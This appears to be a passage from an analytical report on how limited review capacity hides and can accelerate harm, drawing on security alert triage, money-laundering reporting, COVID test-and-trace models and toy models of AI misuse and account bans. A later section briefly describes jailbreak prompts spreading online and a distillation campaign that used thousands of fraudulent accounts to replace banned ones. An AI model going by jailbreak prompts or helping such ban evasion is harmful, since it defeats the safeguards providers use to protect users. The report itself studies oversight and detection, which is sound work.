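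Correcting each group separately doesn't help either. After the first month nobody reads any mild-looking flags, so their confirmed count is zero, and multiplying zero can't produce an estimate.

New types of harm are especially easy to miss. A severity score reflects the kinds of abuse its designers knew about, so an unfamiliar scam can start near the bottom of the list and stay there. Reviewers then can't learn that it should have ranked higher.

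### Alert overload in computer security

Security analysts have the most experience with sorted queues. In the security operations centres of large organisations, they read alerts from software that monitors the network for intruders, and almost all of these alerts are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst there who picked 100 alerts a day at random would find a real one about once every hundred days.

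*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) tested how well different ways of sorting alerts rank the true ones above the false ones. It assumed analysts work down the list until they run out of time. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5.

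Ranking alerts by the severity level set in each detection rule scored 0.72 on average across eight sets of alerts. On three of them it scored between 0.50 and 0.53, where shuffling would score 0.50. So on some networks a team that reads the "critical" alerts first is reading close to a random sample without knowing it, while on others it is reading nearly all the true alerts. These two cases need very different corrections for the unread alerts.

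A weighted mix of signals did much better, averaging 0.92 on data not used to set the weights. The mix included severity, the number of alerts from the same machine within a short time, and the number of different alert types among them. Using the mix to choose which flags to read would help a review team find more harm. It would also widen the gap between read and unread flags, so an estimate that treated the two as alike would be less accurate.

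Uetz and colleagues also tested putting rare types of alert first, which might be expected to help catch unfamiliar harms. On average, it did slightly worse than chance. In some of their data, the attack itself produced most of the alerts, so the rare ones were harmless. All the attacks were simulated, and seven of the eight data sets came from test networks, so these averages may not apply to a working security centre and are even less likely to apply to a chatbot.

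Analysts under pressure also depart from the order the software gives them. According to *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), they often ignore alerts, pass them to colleagues, or disable the rules that generate them. If an analyst closes an alert without reading it, the log may record a review that found nothing, which lowers the hit rate. Disabling a rule removes a whole category of alerts, which makes the queue look better.

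### A simulation of four review policies

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisory body, such as a national regulator or a company's ethics board, that receives more reports about AI risks than it can handle.

The reports in the simulation come from three sources and arrive at random times. Ordinary users send an average of 25 a month, crowdsourced testing events 12, and experts 5. Each report has a cost, which is the work needed to deal with it, and a potential damage. It also has an accessibility between 0 and 1, which measures how easily somebody could run into the problem or exploit it. With accessibility *a* and potential damage *d*, the priority score is

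*p* = log(1 + *ad*).

The logarithm compresses the scores but doesn't change their order, so a supervisor who works strictly by priority takes the reports with the largest *ad* first. A "diversity" policy balances high scores against coverage of different types of risk, such as privacy, bias and security. Under the other two policies, the supervisor takes reports at random or in order of arrival.

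Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with enough capacity for half the incoming work.

| Policy | Mean potential damage of processed reports |
|---|---|
| Priority | 559 |
| Diversity | 458 |
| Random | 205 |
| First come, first served | 181 |

A supervisor who wants to deal with the most serious risks should clearly prefer the priority policy, because the reports it processed had three times the potential damage of those handled in order of arrival. For anyone using the supervisor's records to judge AI risk in general, the comparison with random selection matters more, because random selection should give roughly the average of all incoming reports. The priority policy's records would therefore overstate the typical report's potential damage by a factor of about 2.7.

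Priority review was almost certain to raise this figure, because damage is part of the score. The size of the increase depends on the inputs, which are assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues chose the arrival rates and the distributions of cost, accessibility and damage to resemble earlier studies of user, crowd and expert reporting "qualitatively", and didn't measure them in a real regulator's inbox.

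The damage values, which matter most, follow a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are enormous. The scale is 100 for user reports, 200 for crowdsourced reports and 500 for expert reports, although the paper's parameter table lists 250 for experts. The shape parameter for expert reports is 1.5, and a Pareto distribution with a shape below 2 has infinite variance. A few extreme draws can therefore change an average considerably, even over 100 runs, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

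The simulation also assumes that experts find the most damaging problems, so the priority policy favours experts and neglects ordinary users. With the paper's parameters, an expert report takes about five times as much work on average as a user's report. This makes the neglect worse, because each expert report that the supervisor accepts can crowd out several user reports.

The simulation also includes an equation that links the supervisor's choices to future reporting. A source whose reports the supervisor processes goes on to send more, and a source whose reports it ignores sends fewer. A made-up rate shows how quickly this could matter. If users cut their reports by 10% after every month in which nobody acted on them, the number sent in month *n* + 1 would be

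*r*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9*r*ₙ,

and 25 reports a month would dwindle to about 7 within a year. The supervisor would see fewer complaints and a shorter queue, and might well conclude that the users' problems had been minor or had gone away. Cebrian and colleagues warn of a skewed picture of this kind. Their equation is a plausible guess about how people behave, though, and how strongly real users respond to silence is an empirical matter that a simulation can't settle.

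They then tested the policies on 152,296 real conversations that contained toxic content. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of more than a million exchanges between users and ChatGPT, published by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. No one had recorded how long each conversation would take to review or what damage it did, so they used scores from Detoxify, a program that rates text for insults, threats and obscenity, to approximate both.

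Toxicity scores are a reasonable proxy for how offensive a text is but a poor guide to misuse. A polite request for help with a convincing phishing email may contain nothing toxic, while a crude joke that hurts nobody can score high. Using the same program to estimate both review time and damage also leaves open whether the worst cases take longest to review, which determines how many of them a team can get through.

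Another limit of the WildChat test is that it ran until the backlog was empty, so every conversation was eventually processed under every policy. The test can show which conversations come first, but not which ones a permanently overloaded supervisor would never see.

### When reporters send too much

So far we have taken the flags as given and looked only at what reviewers do with them. In money-laundering control, banks decide what to report, and the law gives them reason to report too much. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this.

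A fraction *α* of transactions are money laundering. For each transaction, the bank sees a signal of whether it is laundering, which is right with probability *δ*. The bank can report the transaction or not, but can't convey how suspicious the transaction is. The government then decides how thoroughly to investigate, and more thorough investigations are more expensive. If the government proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

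Take *α* = 1% and *δ* = 90%. If the bank reports only when the signal is bad, it reports 10.8% of transactions, and the chance that a reported one is laundering is

*αδ* / (1 − *α* − *δ* + 2*αδ*) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3%.

An unreported transaction has about a 0.1% chance of being laundering, so the government knows to look at the reported ones. The bank wouldn't monitor without a fine, and a moderate fine gets it to monitor and report selectively. But if the fine is very large, the bank reports everything, because even a 0.1% chance of having missed laundering is too expensive. Each reported transaction then has a 1% chance of being laundering, which the government knew before it received any reports.

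In the model, the government investigates in proportion to its chance of finding something. With the numbers above, it would prosecute about 7.5 times as much laundering if the bank reported selectively as if it reported everything. Reporting everything leads to exactly as many prosecutions as reporting nothing, and costs more. Takáts recommends lower fines and, where those aren't enough, a fee for each report, so that the sender bears some of the cost of adding to the queue.

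Reports in the model lose value because they no longer separate suspicious activity from ordinary activity. This differs from a full queue, because the government in the model has no fixed limit on its staff. A real agency with a fixed staff would have both problems, and its confirmed count could fall while reports and crime both rose.

The evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Fines had risen steeply, and Takáts points out that American banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the comparison relies on rough estimates that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities for other reasons.

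Italian studies disagree about whether banks cry wolf. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections and found that inspections led them to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, after new rules had given banks more discretion. They concluded that banks were probably crying wolf and that banks had missed fewer launderers, as expected from a lower threshold. But they had no data on missed cases, so they inferred the second conclusion from their model, using police reports as a proxy for the true amount of laundering.

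American banks and other firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened in 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other business. But in 88.6% of the cases it opened, the main subject already had at least one filing on record, and investigators across all agencies searched the database more than 63 million times that year. A report that nobody reads on arrival can still be useful years later, when somebody has another reason to look up the name, but until then it adds nothing to the count of confirmed cases.

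## The epidemic model in which testing runs out of capacity

In the examples so far, overload mostly changed how much harm reviewers found, not how much harm there was. With an infectious disease, it can change both. People who test positive stay at home and infect fewer others, much as a ban may prevent a user's later misuse. So when testing falls behind, there are more infections and officials find a smaller share of them. Budanur and Hof's model combines both effects.

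### The SEIR model

Many epidemic models sort a population into compartments and set the rates at which people move from one to the next. The SEIR model has four compartments. Susceptible people (*S*) can catch the disease, and exposed people (*E*) have caught it but can't pass it on yet. Infectious people (*I*) can pass it on, and removed people (*R*) have either recovered and become immune or died. The daily changes are

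change in *S* = −*βSI*/*N*

change in *E* = *βSI*/*N* − *σE*

change in *I* = *σE* − *γI*

change in *R* = *γI*.

Here *N* is the whole population, and *β* is the number of people that one infectious person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible. People spend an average of 1/*σ* days exposed and 1/*γ* days infectious. Budanur and Hof set these averages to four and five days for COVID-19.

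An infectious person infects *βS*/*N* people a day for 1/*γ* days, so the reproduction number is (*β*/*γ*) × (*S*/*N*). With a *β* of 0.332, it starts at about 1.66 and falls to about 1.49 once a tenth of the population is no longer susceptible. It can only fall, because *β* and *γ* are constant and *S* only shrinks. An SEIR epidemic therefore grows exponentially at first and then slows down.

In Austria's COVID-19 wave of autumn 2020, cases rose slowly for some weeks and then faster than exponentially. A modeller would usually explain this by raising the transmission rate *β* partway through, because people had moved indoors or a more infectious variant had arrived. Budanur and Hof instead kept every parameter constant and added a limit on contact tracing.

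### Adding tests and contact tracing

Their model is called SEIRTC, after the additional compartments for tested people (*T*) and confirmed cases (*C*).

| Compartment | Who is in it | Do they infect others? |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | susceptible people | no |
| *E* | exposed people | not yet |
| *I*ₐ | infectious people who never develop symptoms | yes, at 35% of the usual rate |
| *I*ₛ | infectious people who have symptoms or will develop them | yes |
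| *T*ₛ | uninfected contacts awaiting a test result | no |
| *T*ₑ | exposed contacts awaiting a result | no |
| *T*ᵢ | people with symptoms awaiting a result | no, they isolate |
| *C* | confirmed cases | no, they isolate |
| *R* | removed people, split into known and unknown cases | no |

In the model, an infected person can become a confirmed case in two ways. People with symptoms may get tested because of them, and the model does not limit these tests. Tracers can also find infected people through a confirmed case, but only during the exposed stage, before those people have infected anyone. An infected person who never develops symptoms and whom the tracers miss therefore remains undetected.

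The probability that tracers catch an exposed person in time is

*g* = *κ* × *C*/(*C* + *I*ₛ + *I*ₐ) × *H*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₛ − *T*ₑ).

The fraction in the middle is the share of current infections that officials know about. Tracers can only ask known cases for their contacts, so they catch fewer exposed people when more infections are unknown. The constant *κ* covers everything else that can go wrong, such as false negative tests.

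Tracers also test many contacts who turn out to be uninfected. The number of these tests per day is

*f* = *α* × *C* × *S*/*N* × *H*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₛ − *T*ₑ).

*H* is a step function that equals 1 when the number in its brackets is positive and 0 when it is negative. Tracing works normally while fewer than *T*ₘ contacts are awaiting results, and stops when the number reaches *T*ₘ. (Budanur and Hof smooth the step slightly for the computation.) Results come back after a day on average, and each one frees a place for another contact, so at the limit tracers still test about *T*ₘ contacts a day. If the known cases have *D* contacts a day whom tracers would normally test, the share who get a test is *T*ₘ/*D*. This is the same as the reviewed share *K*/*F* for flags, and as in random review, infected and uninfected contacts are equally likely to go untested.

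### The fit to Austria

Budanur and Hof fitted the model to Austria's confirmed cases and test numbers from 1 September to 3 November 2020, the day the country went into its second lockdown. They took several values from the literature and used a computer search to find seven others, including *T*ₘ, that matched the seven-day averages as closely as possible.

The best fit has a *T*ₘ of about 17,250 and an *α* of 10.84. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so each active confirmed case leads to about 10.8 tests of uninfected contacts a day. At that rate, about 1,600 active cases use up all the tracing capacity. In the model this happens in the days after 15 September, when the trend in Austria's real test numbers also changed visibly.

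From then on, new infections per newly confirmed case rise in the model. The test-positive rate also rises, as it did in Austria.

For comparison, Budanur and Hof fitted two ordinary SEIR models. The first weighted all days equally, and its error in daily cases reached 68.8% because it underestimated the early numbers. The second gave more weight to days with few cases. It underestimated the late numbers, with a largest error of 39.3%. The SEIRTC model's largest error was 25.0%.

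### What happens to the reproduction number

The fitted values also show how much tracing matters. An infected person who never develops symptoms infects 0.5993 × 0.35 people a day for five days, or 1.05 in total. One who develops symptoms infects 0.5993 people a day, but testing shortens the average time they spend infecting others to about 3.3 days, for a total of 1.99. One in five infected people never develops symptoms, so without tracing, each infected person would infect 1.80 others on average. Tracing multiplies this by (1 − *g*).

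Tracers find a fraction *g* of infected people. Among those they miss, testing eventually confirms about 70% of people with symptoms, which is 56% of everyone missed. The detected fraction is therefore *g* + 0.56(1 − *g*). The next table assumes that officials know of 40% of current infections and that nearly everyone is still susceptible.

| Share of contacts that tracers test | Exposed people caught in time (*g*) | Reproduction number | Detected fraction | Infections per confirmed case |
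|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 1.26 | 69% | 1.4 |
| Half | 15% | 1.53 | 62% | 1.6 |
| A tenth | 3% | 1.75 | 57% | 1.8 |
| None | 0% | 1.80 | 56% | 1.8 |

The true reproduction number rises after tracing reaches its limit because more infected people go undetected and don't isolate. The estimate from confirmed cases also rises, but stays below the estimate from all infections. Budanur and Hof computed both estimates with EpiEstim, a standard program that Austria's health agency also used. The estimates matched while the number of infections per confirmed case was constant, and diverged once tracing reached its limit.

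An underestimated growth rate is lower than the true rate, but it can still rise over time. Suppose that infections and confirmed cases both grow by 3% a day before testing reaches capacity. Afterwards, infections grow by 7% a day while the fraction of infections detected shrinks by 1% a day, so confirmed cases grow by about 6% a day. Officials can see that the epidemic has sped up, but they underestimate by how much.

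In the earlier example of saturated review, the confirmed count stayed flat while harm quadrupled. In SEIRTC, by contrast, confirmed cases keep rising because people with symptoms can still get tests. If the model had also capped these tests, confirmed cases could not have exceeded the number of tests, and the estimate might well have fallen.

The uncapped tests also keep the error small. In the table, the detected fraction can only fall from 69% to 56%. Once it stops falling, the estimated reproduction number is correct again, although the infection count is still too low.

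But even a small error grows quickly in a forecast. Suppose the estimate is 1.3, the true value is 1.4, and a new round of infections takes about four and a half days. After 30 days, daily new infections would be about 65% higher than forecast.

The limit also matters for the timing of a lockdown. Budanur and Hof simulated lockdowns by cutting *β* roughly in half and measured how long each took to bring weekly cases down by 10 per 100,000 people. In the SEIR model, lockdowns that started at a higher number of cases needed fewer days, which seems to support the Austrian government's policy of using lockdown as a last resort. In SEIRTC, cases become harder to bring down the longer a lockdown is delayed, because tracing has failed in the meantime.

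### Doubts about the Austrian result

SEIRTC had an advantage in the comparison because Budanur and Hof fitted seven of its parameters and only two in each SEIR model. They also report reduced chi-squared, which compares a model's errors with the random variation expected in counts of that size and is about 1 for a good fit. The value was 86.7 for SEIRTC and 223.1 and 207.1 for the SEIR models, so SEIRTC fits much better than the others but still not well.

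The effects of several of its parameters are also hard to tell apart. Budanur and Hof refitted the model to 100 copies of its output, each with random noise added. Fits with more exposed people at the start, for example, tended to have a lower *α*. Budanur and Hof say their main results hold across these fits. However, the noise was much smaller than the model's actual errors, so the exercise doesn't test whether a different kind of model would explain the data better.

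Budanur and Hof point out that an SEIR model with a *β* that rises in October could probably match the case numbers too. People may have spent more time indoors, and the chancellor at the time, Sebastian Kurz, blamed travellers who had brought the virus back from abroad. Budanur and Hof accept that both could have contributed, but argue that neither explains why the test-positive rate rose at the same time.

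This reply is weaker than it looks, because the test-positive rate rises whenever confirmed cases grow faster than tests, whatever the reason. *Interpreting epidemiological surveillance data* (Bhargav, Kelkar and colleagues, 2025) simulated a district of 100,000 people in the Indian city of Pune. With a fixed number of tests a day, the test-positive rate rose and fell roughly in step with true infections. Colder weather combined with a shortage of tests could therefore have produced the same curve in Austria. The rising rate suggests that testing wasn't keeping up, but not that the shortage sped up the epidemic.

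Bhargav and colleagues also found that the test-positive rate can be high even when contact tracing works well. When tracers found more of each case's contacts, the peak number of infections fell by about 70%, but the peak test-positive rate fell by only about 20%. The rate also stayed high for longer, partly because the epidemic was slower and partly because people with symptoms had to wait while tests went to contacts.

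The biggest weakness is that the undetected fraction comes from the model. Nobody tested random samples of Austrians throughout the autumn to see whether it rose, and very little can be inferred about it from confirmed cases alone. In *Evaluation of undetected cases during the COVID-19 epidemic in Austria*, Rippinger, Bicher and colleagues (2021) simulated the country's spring wave with detection probabilities from 10% to 90%. They could reproduce the official case curve every time by adjusting the chance of infection per contact. Before the peak, the values they needed were all between 5.8% and 6.0%. Budanur and Hof also had test numbers, but these don't measure undetected infections either.

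Infections per confirmed case can also rise without any overload. In the simulation by Rippinger and colleagues, each infected person's chance of detection stayed the same. But while the wave was growing, most infected people were undetected, because many had been infected recently and hadn't been tested yet. The undetected share was smaller around the peak. If a survey found that 60% of infected people were already known, the true detection rate could be 75% if the survey took place a few days before the peak in confirmed cases, or 37% if it took place a few days after. Some of the rise in the Austrian model may therefore come from testing delays, because faster growth means that more of the infected are recent cases.

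The one direct measurement from about the right time is a survey that tested a sample of the population from 12 to 14 November 2020, near the peak of the wave. It found that 3.1% were infected, with a margin of error from 2.6% to 3.5%. *Estimating actual SARS-CoV-2 infections from secondary data* (Rauch, Schenk and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was about 3.6 times the number of documented active cases.

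That ratio is about twice the highest in the table, which suggests that Austria missed considerably more infections than SEIRTC allows. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the survey counted everyone infected at one moment, including people who would test positive later. The survey also can't show whether the ratio had risen since September, and the argument depends on such a rise.

Rauch and colleagues used the November survey and three later estimates to calibrate a formula for undetected infections. With *D* for the number of newly confirmed cases a day and *T* for the number of tests, it says

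undetected infections / *D* = (*N*/*T*)^0.6.

If tests double, the ratio falls by about a third, whether or not tracing has reached its limit. Austria was testing much more in late October than in early September, so the formula implies that officials missed fewer infections per confirmed case as the wave grew, while in SEIRTC they missed more. The formula is hardly decisive, because it uses a single exponent for almost three years and only one of its four calibration points comes from autumn 2020. Still, it shows that a different reasonable model of the same country can reverse the trend in the undetected fraction.

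There is better evidence that tracing itself gets worse as cases rise. *The impact of contact tracing and testing on controlling COVID-19 outbreak* examined the third wave in Hong Kong. As the wave grew, the share of cases that tracers could not link to an earlier case rose from less than 30% to about 50%. Among the cases they could link, the share with a delayed confirmation rose from an average of 73% to about 90%. These findings support the assumption that tracing has limited capacity, but they don't establish how large an effect that limit had in Austria.

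### Other models with limited testing

Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, had already found a more dramatic effect in a simulation of about ten million individual people on a square grid. Each infectious person could infect four fixed neighbours and one random stranger a day. Half of the infected had clear symptoms and went into quarantine at once. When somebody tested positive, nobody could trace the strangers, but the four neighbours also went into quarantine and joined the queue for the 1,000 tests available each day.

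Scarselli and colleagues then varied the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the number of people each case would infect if everybody were susceptible and nobody traced contacts. Without testing, the size of the epidemic increased gradually as *R*₀ rose above 1. With testing, outbreaks died out as long as *R*₀ was below about 2.5, but just above that, about half the population caught the disease.

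In one run of the model, with an *R*₀ of 2.3, testing and tracing held the actual reproduction number just below 1, and the outbreak shrank. In another, with an *R*₀ of 2.7, they held it just above 1, and the outbreak grew slowly until more people needed tests than could get them. Infected people then waited longer and infected more others, which made the queue longer still, and the reproduction number rose back towards its uncontrolled value. Officials in the second run would have seen a nearly controlled epidemic until shortly before it grew out of control.

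The jump persisted with ten times as many tests, and also when more realistic contact networks replaced the grid. Scarselli and colleagues also point to Italy's second wave, where faster-than-exponential growth coincided with a rising test-positive rate, but that comparison has the same weakness as the Austrian one.

*Contact tracing efficiency, transmission heterogeneity, and accelerating COVID-19 epidemics* (Gardner and Kilpatrick, 2021) models contact tracing, which weakens more gradually. In the model, a city of 100,000 people has 15 tracers, who each reach 12 contacts a day. At ten contacts per case, they can keep up with 18 new cases a day. Above that number, the share of contacts they reach falls in the same way as in the capacity formula for flags. If tracing starts five days after a person's first symptoms, the reproduction number rises from about 1.3 to 2.2 as the tracers fall behind.

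Gardner and Kilpatrick compared three epidemics that all started with a reproduction number of 1.35, so an early estimate of that number would have been the same in each. In the first, people kept their distance and nobody traced contacts. The second had 1,500 contact tracers, far more than needed, and the third had 15. In the first two, 53% of the population never caught the disease, compared with only 14% in the third.

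How suddenly things get worse depends on what happens beyond the limit. In the model by Lamata-Otín, Reyna-Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse transition in epidemic spreading subject to detection with limited resources*, detection works normally until the infected share of the population exceeds a threshold *θ*, and then decays exponentially. Without a lockdown, an outbreak reaches the threshold if its peak,

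1 − (1 + ln *R*₀)/*R*₀,

is larger than *θ*. (*R*₀ here already includes the effect of normal detection.) With a threshold of 7%, this happens when *R*₀ exceeds about 1.54. If detection then decays quickly, the total number of infections jumps almost to what it would be without any testing. If it decays slowly, the total rises gradually. So a limit on testing speeds up an epidemic in all of these models, but the sudden jump in its final size isn't inevitable.

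Real tracing teams probably become less effective gradually, rather than working perfectly up to a limit and then failing. Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa (2022), in *A mechanistic model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine*, model testing and tracing as becoming less effective as the workload grows, starting with the first cases. This resembles the gradual losses of a radiation counter. In such a model, the detected fraction starts falling before anyone would call the system overloaded, and the data have no sharp turning point.

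### When testing expands

A rising detected fraction can cause the opposite error. Pitzer and colleagues also simulated a detected fraction that tripled from 5% to 15% over 40 days, as might happen when a country relaxes its rules on who can get a test. This increase adds an average of about 2.7% a day to the growth of confirmed cases, so the estimated reproduction number was too high.

More testing doesn't always cause this error. Pitzer and colleagues separately varied the number of people tested per true case while keeping the share of infections detected at 10%. The additional tests found only uninfected people, so they changed the test-positive rate but not the estimate.

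| Simulated change | Test-positive rate | Estimated reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| Detected fraction rises from 5% to 15% | rises | too high |
| Detected fraction falls from 15% to 5% | falls | too low |
| Tests per true case rise from 0.2 to 0.8 | falls | about right |
| Tests per true case fall from 0.8 to 0.2 | rises | about right |

When the detected fraction falls, the test-positive rate also falls in these simulations but rises in SEIRTC. Pitzer and colleagues kept the number of tests in proportion to true cases, so when fewer infections were detected, more of the tests went to uninfected people. In SEIRTC, tracers run short of tests as infections multiply, and people with symptoms, who are much more likely to be infected, account for a growing share of all tests. We therefore can't tell from the direction of the test-positive rate whether an estimate is too high or too low.

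This was a practical problem in the United States in the spring of 2020. The national test-positive rate rose gradually from mid-March, and Pitzer and colleagues offered two explanations. Officials may have been finding a larger share of infections, in which case the estimated reproduction number was too high. Alternatively, states may have been running out of tests and giving them to the people most likely to be infected. If those states were also missing a growing share of infections, the estimate was too low.

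When the reason for a change in the test-positive rate is unclear, Pitzer and colleagues suggest estimating the reproduction number once from confirmed cases and once from the total number of tests, then treating the two results as possible bounds. This works in their simulations, where tests keep pace with infections. Under the conditions in SEIRTC, confirmed cases grow more slowly than infections, and tests grow more slowly still, so both estimates would be too low.

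## How detection effort and the amount of harm affect each other

In the epidemic models, a shortage of tests speeds up the spread of the disease because infected people who escape detection go on infecting others. A shortage of reviewers can speed up AI misuse in the same way only if undetected abusers lead to more abuse and a ban would have stopped those abusers.

### Which parts of the epidemic model apply to misuse

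| In the epidemic | In AI misuse | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | One abuser shares a method and others copy it | Well for methods that circulate online, badly for people who act alone |
| Testing | Reviewing flags | Well, since both have a limit |
| Contact tracing | Linking one account to others, for example by payment method | Well for organised groups |
| Isolation | Banning an account | Badly if the user can open another account or switch provider |
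| Recovery with immunity | An abuser loses interest | Badly, since the abuser can start again |

The clearest example of misuse that spreads is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Somebody finds a wording that works and posts it, and other people copy it. Cebrian and colleagues looked at more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts became more frequent and more sophisticated until June 2023, when an update to ChatGPT made jailbreaking harder and their number fell.

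An update like this does more than a ban because it disables a method for everybody at once. Confirming one jailbreak can therefore prevent misuse by thousands of people. If the flag that would have revealed the jailbreak is waiting in a backlog, they can all keep using it.

Other misuse hardly spreads. A man who uses a chatbot to write threats to his former partner doesn't usually inspire anyone else to do the same. The number of such people probably depends on how many people use the service, not on how many earlier offenders got away with it.

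Bans are a poor substitute for isolation because banned users can open new accounts. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first, although, as O'Leary wrote, the company already had a system for spotting banned users who come back. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. They gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

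These cases show that banned users can return, but not how often they do. A company that wants to copy a competitor's model has far more money and patience than most people who misuse a chatbot, so most banned users may return much less often.

They also show how a count of bans can overstate the number of abusers. If Anthropic had banned all of that reseller's accounts, it would have added more than 20,000 bans to its total for a single operation. When abusers move to another provider, the first company's count falls even though the abuse continues elsewhere. Anthropic says other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

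Linking accounts to each other is the closest equivalent to contact tracing. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic noticed accounts with identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Such investigations probably take skilled people much longer than an ordinary review. Budanur and Hof's model limits tracing but not the testing of people with symptoms, and an AI company may be in a similar position. When its investigators run out of time, its software can go on banning individual accounts, so the number of bans can keep rising while the networks behind those accounts go undiscovered.

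### A minimal model of misuse and review

A much simpler model than SEIRTC is enough to show how overload could speed up misuse. Let *H* be the number of active abusers. Each of them leads to *r* new ones a week, because other people copy their methods. With enough time, reviewers would find and ban a fraction *a* of all abusers each week, but they can't ban more than *K*. If bans are permanent, then

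*dH*/*dt* = *rH* − min(*aH*, *K*).

Suppose that *r* is 0.15, *a* is 0.12 and *K* is 600 (all invented values). Reviewers keep up until there are 600/0.12 = 5,000 abusers.

| Active abusers | Bans a week | Share of abusers banned each week | Weekly growth in abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 300 | 12% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 600 | 12% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 600 | 3% | 12% |

Below 5,000 abusers, bans grow by 3% a week, just as abuse does, so the published trend is right even though most abusers are still active. Above 5,000, the number of bans stays at 600 while abuse grows faster and faster. If *t* is the number of weeks since reviewers reached their limit, the solution is

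*H*(*t*) = 4,000 + 1,000e^(0.15*t*).

The number of abusers doubles to 10,000 after about 12 weeks and reaches 20,000 after about 18 and a half. If reviewers had kept up, growth would have stayed at 3% and there would have been about 8,700 abusers by then. The overload therefore accounts for more than half of the 20,000, and none of the increase shows up in the ban count.

Hiring more reviewers would only slow this growth to 3% a week, because a fully staffed team finds 12% of abusers a week while copying adds 15%. To reverse the growth, the company would also need better detection.

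When *a* is 0.20, abuse shrinks by 5% a week as long as reviewers can keep up. They reach their limit of 600 bans a week at 3,000 abusers, but bans still outnumber new abusers until there are 4,000. Above that, new abusers outnumber bans and abuse keeps growing.

A service that starts with 3,900 abusers would have about 2,400 after 20 weeks, while one that starts with 4,100 would have about 6,000. Both would ban exactly 600 accounts a week for the first 15 weeks, so nobody could tell from the ban count at which service the number of abusers was falling.

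Other models with limited resources have similar thresholds. In the simulation by Scarselli and colleagues, testing could stop a small outbreak of a disease with a basic reproduction number of 2. But when 10,000 people were already infectious, there were too few tests to stop it. A 30-day lockdown then brought the outbreak permanently under control if the lockdown lowered the reproduction number by more than about 0.7. A slightly weaker lockdown only delayed the epidemic.

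Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues (2015), in *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics*, studied a disease that people can catch repeatedly, which is closer to misuse by returning offenders. Healthy people pay for the treatment of the sick, so the budget shrinks as the disease spreads. Let *i* be the share of people who are ill, *q* the rate at which they recover with treatment, and *c* the cost of each recovery, measured in what one healthy person contributes per unit of time. The budget falls when

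*cqi* > 1 − *i*.

If *cq* is 4, this happens once more than 20% of people are ill. The money eventually runs out and fewer people recover. In the simplest version of the model, everybody ends up infected, which can happen even if the disease would have died out with unlimited treatment. Misuse of an AI service doesn't usually shrink the budget for reviewing it, so the collapse in this model is more severe than any the fixed limit *K* would produce.

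The amount of harm that overload adds also depends on whether misuse spreads. In an alternative model, a fixed number of new abusers arrive each week, regardless of how many are already active. With an *a* of 0.20 and 500 arrivals a week, the number of abusers settles at 2,500. With 700 arrivals, it passes the reviewers' limit of 3,000 and then grows by 100 a week instead of exponentially, while the ban count again stays at 600. At that rate, the number of abusers takes 30 weeks to double. If each abuser acts only once, a ban comes too late to prevent any harm, so overload hides harm but doesn't increase it.

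Abuse can grow even without overload if banned abusers return. If a fraction *ρ* of them immediately open new accounts, reviewers who keep up remove only (1 − *ρ*)*a* of all abusers each week. If *a* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.15, abuse grows whenever more than a quarter of banned abusers return. Publishing the rate of return would therefore be at least as useful as publishing the number of bans.

The model leaves out several things that would slow runaway growth in abuse. Some abusers give up on their own, and the number of people who want to misuse an AI model is finite. As abusers become a larger share of users, a larger share of flags are correct, so the same reviewers can ban more people. The model gives a reason to expect growth to speed up when review falls behind, but it can't predict by how much for a real service.

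### Deterrence when enforcement is spread thin

Review can also reduce misuse by people who haven't been banned, if the risk of a ban deters them. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report on crime control funded by the US Department of Justice, argues that an offender's risk of punishment depends partly on how many other people are offending. If police can punish only a fixed number of offenders, each additional offence lowers the risk for everybody, which encourages more offences. Kleiman calls this "enforcement swamping" and compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

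The same place, with the same people and police, can therefore have a lot of crime or very little. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to misuse a model. Twenty would do it at any risk, and the other 980 only if the chance of suspension is below 50%. The company can suspend 100 accounts a month, each for one month. Misuse can then stay high or low indefinitely. If all 1,000 people misuse the model, the chance of suspension is 10%, so they continue. If only the 20 do, each is certain to be suspended, which deters the other 980.

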